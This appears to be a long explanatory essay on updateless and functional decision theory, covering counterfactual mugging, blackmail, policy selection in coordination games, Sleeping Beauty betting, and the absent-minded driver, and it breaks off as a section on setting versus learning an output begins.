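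The argument from commitment applies equally to both cases. An agent who is equally unsure about the coin and the digit would agree to both deals in advance on the same terms. If that is a good reason to pay once the coin has landed, it is also a good reason to pay once she knows the digit.

### Which prior to use

The figure of $4,950 assumes a prior in which Omega is the only predictor the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post introduces another, called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would refuse to pay Omega and nothing to anyone else. It asks no questions and offers no choices. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, with Omega as the only alternative. The agent's two policies are worth:

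Pay Omega: (1 − p) × $4,950

Refuse Omega: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. (Another commenter gets 31% with a fee of $1,000.) If the two predictors are equally likely, as one participant suggests, she should refuse.

One commenter points out that an updateless agent isn't entitled to the natural reply, which is that she is standing in front of Omega and so knows she hasn't met No-mega. If she may use what she has learned about which predictor she is facing, it is hard to see why she may not also use what she has learned about the coin, and then she refuses to pay. If she may use neither, she has to weigh every predictor she might have met.

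Defenders of paying argue that there could just as easily be a predictor that rewards people who would pay Omega, which would cancel out No-mega. They may be right, but the case for paying then depends on judging that imaginary predictors balance out, which is a much less secure basis than a fair coin.

The coin raises a similar difficulty. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so someone who measured the throw exactly would know before it landed that it would come up tails. With a perfect predictor, paying is worthwhile only if the prior probability of heads is above about 1%, so that person would refuse. "Fair" describes what a particular person didn't know at a particular time, and the agent needs a reason to evaluate the choice from that state of ignorance instead of an earlier or later one.

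In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski calls the choice of prior a "basic problem with UDT" and asks how much information the agent should use. He also wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent belief states. He has sometimes thought that updatelessness is doomed and that decision theorists must find some other way to justify paying Omega, and he considers this a reasonable view.

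For an artificial agent, the creator's beliefs are at least one natural candidate for the prior. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that the algorithm should return whatever its creator would have entered for that input in a giant lookup table. The creator wrote the program before the coin toss and would have wanted it to pay. A person has no designer whose beliefs could serve as her prior, and she had no beliefs at birth about coins or money.

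### Caring only about the actual branch

An agent might accept all of Dai's reasoning and reply that she doesn't care what happens in the heads program. She wants money in the world she is actually in, where the coin landed tails.

Values of this kind are called indexical, because she can state them only with a word like "I", "here" or "now". Dai's utility function can't express them, because its input is the complete histories of all the programs, and none of those histories is marked as the one she is in. She could have given the heads program a low weight from the start, but she can't reduce its weight when she learns that the coin landed tails.

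In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai acknowledges that UDT avoids indexical values by assuming that the agent has none, although people seem to have them. He also points out that such values are not reflectively consistent, so an agent who has them would want to change them. Before the toss, such an agent cares equally about both outcomes but can foresee that after tails she will care about only one. If she knew about Omega's offer, she would want to change her later values, because they will cost her an expected $4,950.

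This gives her a good reason to change before the toss, but it does not show that she is making a mistake afterwards if she hasn't changed. The objection is therefore strong. UDT specifies how an agent with fixed preferences over whole histories should act to satisfy them, but someone without such preferences needs a further argument for adopting them.

Several commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* try to give a reason to pay. One suggests imagining that Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated asking you for $100 and you refused." You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. Another participant replies that the coin has already landed and she has lost. The same disagreement arises over the hitchhiker, but the hitchhiker who pays is alive because of her policy, while the agent who pays Omega has gained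 nothing from hers.

A symmetrical version of the case removes that difference. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who cares about both outcomes always pays and gains $9,900. An agent who cares only about the actual outcome reasons that her prize depends on what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way, which she isn't now deciding. She keeps her $100 and would have kept it in the other case too, so she always gains nothing. Her two possible selves are in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma and both defecting.

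This version supports paying more strongly than Nesov's does, because the agent who pays is richer however the coin lands. But it doesn't establish that she has to care about worlds that aren't actual. She faces nearly the same problem on heads as on tails, so she may conclude that one line of reasoning settles both answers. In that case, paying brings her $10,000 in the actual world, and a TDT agent could pay for the same reason that she cooperates with a copy. If Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, the two problems differ more, and she has less reason to assume that the same reasoning settles both.

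A 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, keeps the recommendations but bases them on a different motive, something like cooperating with one's past self, which it treats as outside decision theory. Many people who find it absurd to pay for the sake of an imaginary world may find this easier to accept. But in Nesov's case the agent's earlier self made no commitment, because she had never heard of the deal. The agent would be honouring an agreement she would have made, which binds her less than a promise would.

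### Blackmail and fixed strategies

The agent can treat Omega's rules as fixed because they are part of the problem, but other people may choose their strategies with her in mind. Critics worry that a UDT agent takes a blackmailer's strategy as given and pays, without noticing that he is threatening her only because he expects her to pay.

In a simple case, this doesn't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can run a program that will publish damaging information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor and runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent whose output on seeing the threat is "pay" therefore receives the threat and loses $1,000, while one whose output is "refuse" never receives it and loses nothing. An FDT agent refuses, and so does a UDT1 agent who traces the same prediction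 through her world-programs.

They also consider a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. If there is a 0.09% chance that she threatens someone who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $900. Paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses even after receiving the letter. If the chance is above 0.1%, the agent pays.

A blackmailer who threatens everybody, whatever he expects them to do, is harder to deal with. Paying him costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so a UDT1 agent pays. That seems sensible if his stubbornness has nothing to do with her. But he may have made himself stubborn because he foresaw that agents like her would pay stubborn blackmailers. If she treats his strategy as fixed, she pays, as he foresaw. She refuses if she traces his strategy back to that forecast, because she finds that he would have had no reason to become stubborn if her output had been "refuse".

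UDT1 lets her consider more than his final strategy. Dai's procedure counts anything in a program that is logically related to her output, including a forecast made long before the threat. But she finds the connection only if her mathematical intuition is good enough.

The blackmailer could also have committed himself without thinking about her, which would leave no forecast for her to trace. If she also commits to refusing without thinking about him, both may be worse off. Each has an incentive to commit before working out what the other will do. This is called a commitment race. In his later post, Dai lists commitment races among the open problems and says they extend to agents racing to commit after as little reasoning as possible.

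Dai gives another example in which agents who don't respond to predictions do well. In a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents and a few CDT agents, random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which type of agent they are facing. Suppose 10% follow CDT and the payoffs are those of the exact-copy case. A UDT agent who cooperates expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If she defected, the other UDT agents would defect too and she would get 1, so she cooperates. A CDT agent always defects and expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

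This is awkward for anyone who defends updateless theories by comparing how well different kinds of agent do. The CDT agents here earn more than the UDT agents, although each UDT agent chooses the output that is best for her. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably reply that the two kinds of agent face different problems, since a UDT agent's choice affects most of the population and a CDT agent's choice affects almost nobody. But a causal theorist can say something similar about Newcomb's problem, where the agents who take one box find more money in front of them.

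## Two rooms: choosing an action or a whole policy

A UDT1 agent pays Omega because she evaluates her outputs using her prior probabilities. But she chooses an output only for the input she received, and has to guess what she would return for any other. In 2010 Dai found a case where this can cost her money even though she never updates. He described it in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, where he replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1.

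Omega copies an agent and gives the copies different numbers. We can picture them in separate rooms, one with a 1 on the wall and the other with a 2. Each copy chooses option A or B, and they can't communicate. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Both copies know these rules.

| Policy | On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Total for both copies | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
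| AA | A | A | $0 | Loses |
| AB | A | B | $20 | Wins |
| BA | B | A | $20 | Wins |
| BB | B | B | $0 | Loses |

The copies want the same thing, and either of the two winning policies would get it for them.

### How a UDT1 agent can lose

Suppose the agent sees 1. She considers what would follow if her algorithm S returned A on the input "1", and then what would follow if it returned B. Both answers depend on what S returns on "2", which she is not choosing. Let r be her probability that it returns A there. Counting both copies' winnings, her options are worth:

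A: (1 − r) × $20

B: r × $20

If r is 0.6, A is worth $8 and B is worth $12, so she chooses B. Her copy sees 2 and has to guess what S returns on "1". Neither has any reason to think that S is more likely to return A on one number than on the other, so the copy also uses 0.6 and chooses B, and they both get nothing. If r is exactly one half, the options tie, and a fixed rule such as "take the first in alphabetical order" makes them both choose A.

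She gains nothing by treating the two outputs as linked. If she thinks the other copy will return whatever she returns, as in the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, both options are worth $0 and she is back to a tie. Updating on seeing 1 would not change the figures, because both rooms exist whichever number she sees.

In the two rooms, an agent who picks the best output for each input may not end up with the best policy. Dai had assumed she always would, since UDT1 takes account of logical connections between her instances.

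She can still win under UDT1. Suppose her mathematical intuition makes her certain that S returns A on "1" and B on "2". In the first room she expects the other copy to choose B, so she chooses A. In the second she expects A, so she chooses B. Both expectations are correct, and the copies win. Whenever she is certain, and right, about what S returns on the other number, she wins, because she chooses the opposite.

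But the mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for working out consequences, and nothing in the problem would lead such a method to AB rather than BA. A programmer who builds in the belief that S follows AB has solved the problem herself instead of leaving it to the agent.

Even accurate beliefs don't always lead an agent to the best choice. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks her to choose between $10 and $20. A simulation determines what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two answers differ. If s is the probability she assigns to the simulated answer being "$20", asking for $20 is worth s × $20 and asking for $10 is worth (1 − s) × $10, so she asks for $10 whenever s is below one third. An agent who is sure that she would say "$10" on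 both heads and tails will therefore say "$10" either way. Her beliefs about herself will be correct, but she will get $10 when she could have had $20.

### UDT1.1

Under UDT1.1, the agent chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. In UDT1, as McAllister sets it out, the mathematical intuition takes an input, an output and a combination of histories, and returns a probability. In UDT1.1 it takes only a policy, f, and a combination of histories. In the notation used for UDT1, the formula becomes:

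UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ P_f(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

P_f is the probability that the world-programs would run in the way described if the agent implemented f. She proceeds as follows:

1. Put the input aside without using it.
2. Calculate EU(f) for every policy.
3. Pick the policy with the highest value, using a fixed rule to break ties.
4. Look at the input and return that policy's output for it.

In the two rooms, both copies calculate the totals in the table above and find AB and BA tied at $20. They break the tie alphabetically and choose AB, so the copy who sees 1 returns A and the copy who sees 2 returns B. The same rule made the UDT1 copies lose, but it works here because both copies use it to choose between complete policies from the same list. The coin example has no tie, because saying "$20" on both sides is worth $20, saying "$10" on both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are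 worth nothing.

It makes sense for the agent in the first room to choose an output for "2", even though she has seen a 1 and only her output for "1" will leave her room. The first three steps don't use the number, so both copies do the same calculation and get the same result. Each can therefore rely on the other to do her part. One could instead say that each copy predicts the other and controls only herself, but the copies would still win.

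It also doesn't matter how long she has known her number. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai defines the input as all of the agent's memories and what she is sensing, so a number she learned hours before hearing about the game still counts as input. For the same reason, a single policy can cover a long conversation in which later inputs depend on earlier outputs.

### The policy form of FDT

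FDT's printed equation has the same gap as UDT1. The agent in the first room sets F(1), her copy sets F(2), and neither variable lies downstream of the other. But the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer ranges over policies, and they say in their footnote that this makes a difference in "certain multi-agent dilemmas". With π for a policy and F for the agent's whole decision function, this version amounts to:

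FDT, policy form: EU(π) = Σ P(o | do(F = π)) × U(o)

The agent takes the best π and does what it prescribes for her observation. The graph for the two rooms then has a node for the policy above both outputs:

Output on 1 ← Policy → Output on 2

Setting the node to AB gives each copy $10, as in UDT1.1.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues against the printed equation with a different example. Somebody clones a deterministic agent and randomly makes one twin a guard and the other an inmate. Each twin learns her own role, then plays a prisoner's dilemma against the other. The table lists the inmate's payoff first and the guard's second.

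| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

An FDT agent who finds that she is the guard sets F(guard). According to the post, this doesn't change F(inmate), so she defects, and the inmate defects for the same reason. They get 0 and −1 when they could have had 4 and 3. An agent who knew about the game in advance would want to follow a different theory when she played it. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for giving agents a reason to abandon it, and the post makes the same criticism of FDT.

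According to the post, a defender could not justify adding an arrow between the two outputs to the graph. A function can consistently return "defect" for guards and "cooperate" for inmates, so neither output determines the other. Some earlier computation might determine both, but setting F(guard) cuts the arrow from that computation to F(guard), as happened with the twins who only approximate the ideal theory.

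A commenter then pointed to the footnote. If the agent sets a policy node upstream of every individual decision, she can choose "cooperate in either role". The post's author agreed that this seems to work and noted that UDT had needed the same fix.

The repair does work, but the policy node is not what makes the difference in this game. The post assumes that an FDT agent rates outcomes without updating. If so, the guard has to give weight to the possibility that she might have been the inmate, facing a guard who runs F(guard). With an even chance of each role, her average payoffs are:

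| Outputs | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3.5 |
| One cooperates, whichever it is | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −0.5 |

Setting F(guard) to "cooperate" gains her 3 if F(inmate) is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so she cooperates even though she sets one output at a time. The post's conclusion holds only if she has already updated on being the guard, and in that case she defects even with a policy node. The best policy for the guard is then "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate", which is worth 6 to her, while the inmate prefers the reverse. Both defect because each carries out her own part of the policy she prefers.

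So the guard and the inmate are a test of updating, and the two rooms are a better example of why the footnote matters.

### Three answers to "what am I?"

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski divides agents by what they take themselves to be. An agent may identify with one physical instance and compare the acts open to that instance, averaging over the possibilities if she doesn't know which one she is. She may identify with all her instances and compare acts as if they would all act the same way. Or she may identify with her policy and compare policies. He avoids saying that she chooses her algorithm, because she controls only the mapping from inputs to outputs that it carries out, not the whole algorithm.

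Going by their formulas, the theories fit into his scheme like this:

| The agent takes herself to be | Updates before choosing | Uses the prior |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | CDT, EDT | None of the theories here |
| All her instances | TDT, by its formula | UDT1, FDT's printed equation |
| Her policy | TDT, in Demski's view | UDT1.1, FDT's policy form |

EDT is hard to classify. An EDT agent compares the acts of one body, but she often chooses as if she controlled all her instances, because she treats her act as evidence about the others. Demski says that causal theorists tend to see this as a mistake, but he thinks EDT is roughly right for slightly wrong reasons.

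Demski thinks that TDT contained the idea of controlling one's policy, "just not coupled with the actual updatelessness part". The published theory only weakly supports this. Yudkowsky's node stands for a computation with its inputs filled in, which would put TDT in the middle row. Dai also suspected that TDT had the same bug as UDT1, according to *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*. A TDT agent wins in the two rooms if Demski is right, but may lose if the formula is the better guide. Either way, she refuses to pay Omega.

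Demski also suggests that an agent can accept the middle answer and stop there. She would understand the ordinary Newcomb's problem but might find the transparent version baffling or badly defined, because the predictor responds to what she would do if she saw a full box. He says nearly everybody who has thought hard about these questions agrees that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you, while updatelessness is still in dispute. That may be true of his colleagues, but causal decision theorists reject this kind of control, and many of them have thought about Newcomb's problem for decades.

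### Choosing policies without giving up updating

Choosing a whole policy and declining to update are separate steps, and counterfactual mugging tests only the second. Adding the two games from this section gives the following results:

| | Counterfactual mugging | Two rooms | Guard and inmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, after updating | Refuses | Can lose | Defects |
| One output, by the prior | Pays | Can lose | Cooperates |
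| Whole policy, after updating | Refuses | Wins | Defects |
| Whole policy, by the prior | Pays | Wins | Cooperates |

An agent in the two rooms who updates on seeing 1 still ranks AB and BA above the other policies, because both copies receive the same amount. A guard and an inmate who both update rank the policies differently, because their payoffs differ. Choosing a policy lets instances coordinate when they already agree on what they want, but it doesn't make them agree.

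Someone who dislikes paying Omega can still solve the two rooms by choosing a policy. She can keep updating on everything she sees and need not care about worlds her observations have ruled out.

### Policies under causal decision theory

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Carlsmith wondered whether an agent who evaluates policies but thinks of herself as a physical object would choose differently from one who identifies with her algorithm. The first agent would follow a policy-based form of CDT. She supposes that her body has a different set of dispositions, such as the row AB instead of BB, and works out the physical effects. All four rows describe possible agents, so she never has to suppose that a fixed computation returned something it doesn't return. Schwarz's proposal against FDT, that an agent should suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A, has the same advantage.

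Her answers depend on when she imagines the change. If she installs AB before Omega copies her, both copies inherit it and win. If she installs it after the copying, she changes only the dispositions in her own room, where the entry for "2" will never be used. She then compares (1 − r) × $20 with r × $20, just as a UDT1 agent does. A UDT1.1 agent avoids this problem because she sets the result of the calculation wherever it takes place.

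LessWrong describes a similar effect in counterfactual mugging. A CDT agent who can commit herself before Omega scans her will agree to pay, since the scan will pick up her commitment. If Omega asks after the scan but before revealing how the coin landed, she refuses. (This assumes that she doesn't suspect she is the simulation.)

A causal theorist may also rate a plan highly without thinking that anyone should carry it out. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be a rational choice for someone whose options were complete plans. A plan is rationally implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally choose what it tells her to do. In the two rooms case, the plan AB is both. An ordinary CDT agent who settled on AB before the copying will expect her copy to choose B, so she has good reason to choose A. But the plan to cooperate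 in either role is choosable and not implementable. It has the highest average payoff before the cloning, but afterwards a guard who expects the inmate to cooperate gains 2 by defecting.

Everyday threats have this structure too. In an example from LessWrong, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under standard game theory, it is irrational for Alice to carry out the threat, because by then she can only lose by it, even though Bob would not have stolen from a person who carries out such threats. A UDT agent carries out the threat if thefts from people who do so are rare enough.

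Policy-based CDT therefore avoids logical counterfactuals, but its defenders have to say which moment the agent should imagine changing and why she should stick to the plan later. If she imagines changing a moment before the copying, the theory gives the same answers as UDT1.1 in the two rooms and in the game between guard and inmate. When two agents run the same algorithm but have no common origin, no such moment exists.

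### Whether an agent can search every policy

The list of policies quickly becomes too long to search. An agent whose input is only 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If each input allows two outputs, the number of her policies has more than 315,000 digits. A person's memories contain far more than 20 binary digits. If the set of inputs is infinite, an agent who evaluates the policies one by one will never finish.

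The usual reply is that the formula defines the right answer without specifying how to find it. Mathematicians solve problems about infinite sets without checking every member, and an agent can often find the best policy without checking every policy. She can choose the output for each input separately, as UDT1 recommends, except where the inputs interact, as the two numbers on the walls do. She also has to find the policy only once, since the calculation doesn't use the input she receives.

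This is a good defence of UDT1.1 as a standard, but it is less helpful to agents who have to approximate it. The copies win because they do exactly the same calculation. Suppose the second room has a faster computer, and the longer search leads that copy to BA while the first copy settles on AB. Both then choose A and get nothing. They could avoid this by agreeing on a computation limit in advance, but that would waste the faster machine's extra power, and instances of one agent may face problems too different for a common limit to make sense.

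For copies who want the same thing, choosing a shared policy by the four steps of UDT1.1 is still the better way to coordinate. Strangers with nothing in common also manage to coordinate, so the instances of an agent might instead share only their values and deal with one another as strangers would. That approach would be more general, but nobody has yet produced a method for strangers that is as definite as UDT1.1.

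The formulas in this section don't extend to agents who want different things. Suppose that two otherwise identical agents choose between C and D, and both get nothing if they choose the same. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 5 and the one who chose C gets 4, so each wants to be the one who chooses D. If neither has ever been unsure which of the two she is, they have no common prior standpoint from which to average the payoffs, and the formulas don't determine who should give way.

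## Sleeping Beauty: counting the same copies twice

In the two-rooms case there are always two copies, so the agent learns nothing about their number from finding herself in one of the rooms. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000, the number of instances depends on a coin toss. Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and erase her memory of Monday in between. All the wakings seem exactly alike to her. Each time she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed tails?

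Halfers give heads a probability of one half, because that was Beauty's probability on Sunday and she has learned nothing since. She always knew she would wake at least once. Thirders give heads one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, two thirds of the wakings would follow tails.

Each answer follows from a general rule for beliefs about which instance one is (self-locating beliefs). Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Beauty multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by the number of instances in it that share her present experience, then rescales. Tails contains two such instances and heads one, so tails rises to 2/3. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the version that matters here, she only rules out worlds that contain no such instance. Both worlds contain at least one, so tails stays at 1/2, which she splits equally between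 Monday and Tuesday.

### Three ways to price a ticket

Suppose that at each waking somebody offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She has the same information every time and runs the same algorithm, so if she buys at one waking she buys at all of them. That means one ticket on heads and two on tails. If the price is c dollars, she can work out the value of buying in three ways:

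Prior, controlling both wakings: 1/2 × 2(1 − c) − 1/2 × c = 1 − 3c/2

SIA, controlling one waking: 2/3 × (1 − c) − 1/3 × c = 2/3 − c

SIA, controlling both wakings: 2/3 × 2(1 − c) − 1/3 × c = 4/3 − 5c/3

The first two calculations give a highest acceptable price of 2/3 of a dollar, and the third gives 4/5. At 75 cents, an agent who uses the third expects to gain about 8 cents by buying. But she would make 50 cents on tails and lose 75 cents on heads, an average loss of 12.5 cents per run of the experiment.

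The extra waking on tails should count once. An agent who reasons from the prior counts it as a second ticket. An agent who uses SIA and controls only one waking counts it by making tails more probable. An agent who uses SIA and controls both wakings counts it in both ways, so she weights tails four to one when two to one is correct. An EDT agent who follows SIA makes this mistake because she treats buying now as evidence that she also buys at the other waking. A CDT agent who follows SIA avoids it because she holds the other waking fixed.

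| Probability of tails | Wakings she controls | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Both | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | One | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Both | 4/5 |
| 1/2 | One | 1/2 |

In the last row, a CDT agent who follows SSA never counts the extra waking, so she turns down 60-cent tickets that would earn her an average of 10 cents.

A bookmaker can exploit the double count with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses Beauty money however the coin lands. On Sunday he charges her 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1.22 on heads, which she values at 61 cents. At each waking he sells her a ticket for 78 cents that pays $1 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she gains 62 cents on the Sunday ticket and loses 78 cents on the tails ticket, for a net loss of 16 cents. If it lands tails, she loses 60 cents on the Sunday ticket and gains 22 cents on each of two tails tickets, which is also a net loss of 16 cents.

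Rachael Briggs pointed out that Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers works only on those who also follow CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer answer, therefore rejects CDT for this problem. Schwarz raises a related difficulty about choosing an updating rule. Beauty can be confident that, if the coin landed tails, she follows the same rule on both days, so the best rule may depend on whether she assesses it by EDT or CDT.

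### When CDT with SIA matches the prior

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves that the first two calculations agree whenever the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each waking and no choice affects how many wakings follow or what Beauty knows at them. A tails waking then contributes to the prior average in proportion to the prior probability of tails. SIA gives each waking a probability in the same proportion, so a CDT agent who follows SIA weights the wakings correctly.

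The agreement can fail when payoffs depend on combinations of choices. In another of Conitzer's examples there is no coin. Beauty wakes three times for certain and presses Left or Right each time, with no memory of the other wakings. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. A CDT agent who is sure that her other two presses match each other reasons as follows:

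| Her other two presses | She presses Left now | She presses Right now |
|---|---|---|
| Both Left | $200 | $300 |
| Both Right | $0 | $100 |

Right is better by $100 in both rows, so she presses it every time and gets $100 when she could have had $200. SIA and SSA both give each day a probability of one third, so her beliefs don't explain the loss. Conitzer warns against judging a rule for forming beliefs only by how much money its followers make.

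### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a driving problem in 1997 in which one output affects the same journey twice. A driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has passed another.

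Continuing once and then exiting would be ideal, but she can't follow that plan, because she has to do the same thing at both exits. If she always exits she gets 0, and if she always continues she gets 1. She does better by randomising. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her average payoff from the prior is:

p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An agent who remembers everything never needs to randomise when she faces no opponent, but *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that an absent-minded one may need to.

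A CDT agent who follows SIA has no reason to depart from this policy. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so she thinks there is a 3/5 chance that she is at the first. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 1 if she is at the second exit. If she is at the first, continuing is worth 2, because at the second she will exit with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 on average, the same as leaving.

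EDT with SSA also leads to the same policy. In the comments on the post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, has the driver split the probability of each journey equally among the exits she reaches on it. Her payoff is the same at every point of a journey, so her expected payoff is again 4p − 3p².

If she follows EDT with SIA, she gives double weight to any journey on which she reaches two exits. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, she values continuing with probability p at (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. She gives too little weight to the risk of leaving at the first exit, because journeys that end there contain only one instance of her. Under the prior, her policy has an expected value of about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for the best policy.

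### Whether FDT inherits the problem

An EDT agent counts twice because she takes credit for what all her instances do. An FDT agent takes the same credit. *Operationalizing FDT* argues that an FDT agent who updates by SIA will therefore also bet at four to one on tails. The post leaves open the remote possibility that some elegant feature of FDT prevents this, but doesn't identify one.

The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published avoids the problem because it doesn't update the probabilities on the observation. Beauty sets her output for a waking, keeps the probability of tails at one half, and pays up to 2/3. The argument does apply to an agent who updates first and then sets an output for all her instances, as a TDT agent does. Recomputing what lies downstream doesn't help her, because the coin is not downstream of her choice. TDT's formula contains no rule for self-locating belief,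 so a TDT agent's highest price is 4/5 if she adds SIA and 2/3 if she adds SSA.

Adopting SSA does not always fix the problem, as another example from Conitzer shows. Somebody tosses a fair three-sided coin. On heads, Beauty wakes once and sees a red light; on tails, she wakes once and sees a blue light; on edge, she wakes twice, once with each light. (The colours are added here for illustration.) At every waking she chooses Left, which pays $3 on heads or tails, or Right, which pays $2 on edge. Before the toss, always choosing Left has an expected value of 2/3 × $3 = $2, and always choosing Right has an expected value of 1/3 × $4, or about $1.33.

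If she sees red, she rules out tails, and heads and edge each have probability 1/2 under both SIA and SSA. The two colours play the same role, so she expects to make the same choice on seeing blue. Left is now worth 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 and Right is worth 1/2 × $4 = $2, so she chooses Right. But by ruling out tails, she ignores a world where her choice also matters, through the instance that sees blue. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), also by Conitzer, uses a similar case to guarantee a loss for both halfers and thirders.

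*Operationalizing FDT* avoids double counting through its rule that the agent never updates on observations. She can still bet sensibly, as Dai's urn example showed, but her beliefs about the physical world never change from her prior. The rule also commits her to paying Omega in counterfactual mugging, so someone who wants to control all her instances but keep her $100 can't adopt it.

A commenter on the post asks why anyone should regret giving up updates if betting still works. The regret makes sense for someone who wants her probabilities to describe what has probably happened as well as guide her bets. She could return to CDT with SIA, which is compatible with updating, but the post rejects this because its author thinks CDT gives bad advice elsewhere. In one example, somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two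 copies press a button and loses $1 for each copy that presses it, so she gains $997 if all three press. A CDT agent who expects the other two copies to act alike reasons that if both press, they will reach the threshold without her, and if neither does, her own press won't be enough. In either case pressing only loses her $1, so none of the copies presses.

Some people would keep both EDT and the update. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes that Dutch books and double counting are decisive objections. An agent who keeps both aims to do best by her current beliefs, so on waking she no longer tries to maximise her expected payoff by Sunday's beliefs. In the bookmaker's example, she already holds the Sunday ticket when she wakes. By her new probabilities, she expects to lose about 19 cents if she declines the tails tickets, so she prefers to buy them and lose 16 cents for certain.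 This explains why she buys, but it is a weaker defence than that of someone who refuses to pay Omega. That person keeps $100 in the actual world, while Beauty loses money there however the coin landed.

### Which copies each theory can coordinate

*CDT=EDT=UDT* first suggested that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA and UDT1 amount to the same theory. The post now includes a correction from Dai, who ranks the three theories by which instances they can coordinate.

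CDT with SIA ranks lowest because it can fail even when the instances see the same thing. Dai changes the driver's payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. The driver should always continue. But if she expects to exit at every opportunity, she is certain that she is at the first exit. If she continued, she would expect to exit at the second and get 0, so she exits now and gets 1. An EDT agent who follows SSA treats both choices as changing together, so she compares 2 for continuing with 1 for exiting, and continues.

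EDT with SSA, as the discussion defines it, can't coordinate instances that see different things. Suppose, in the same two rooms, that each copy now gets $5 if both choose B, $1 if both choose A and nothing if they differ. An agent using EDT with SSA who sees 1 and expects to choose A on seeing 2 will choose A, because she holds her other output fixed. A UDT1 agent whose mathematical intuition treats the two outputs as linked will choose B. Such a link doesn't help in the original game, where only UDT1.1 is sure to win.

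| | Instances that see the same thing | Instances that see different things |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | Can fail | Can fail |
| EDT with SSA | Coordinates them | Can fail |
| UDT1 | Coordinates them | Coordinates some |
| UDT1.1 | Coordinates them | Coordinates them |

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves part of this ranking. A policy passes the paper's test if it gives the agent no reason to change her output for any single observation. Every policy that is best by the prior passes under EDT with SSA, and every policy that passes under EDT with SSA also passes under CDT with SIA, but neither statement holds in reverse.

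CDT with SIA has a practical advantage. Tewolde and colleagues show that a policy passes its test exactly when it meets the standard first-order condition for a maximum of the prior value, so an agent can look for such a policy by making gradual improvements. Finding the best policy, by contrast, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

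## The termite letter and Troll Bridge: setting an output or learning it

An EDT agent and an FDT agent can both act as if they controlled all their instances, but an FDT agent sets an output and works out what follows, while an EDT agent supposes that she has learned what she will do. An updateless agent could do either with the output of her algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares would have her set it, while Dai would have her suppose she has learned it.

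### Two operations on one output

In the notation used so far, the two operations are:

Setting: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

Learning: EU(a) = Σ P(o | F(x) = a) × U(o)

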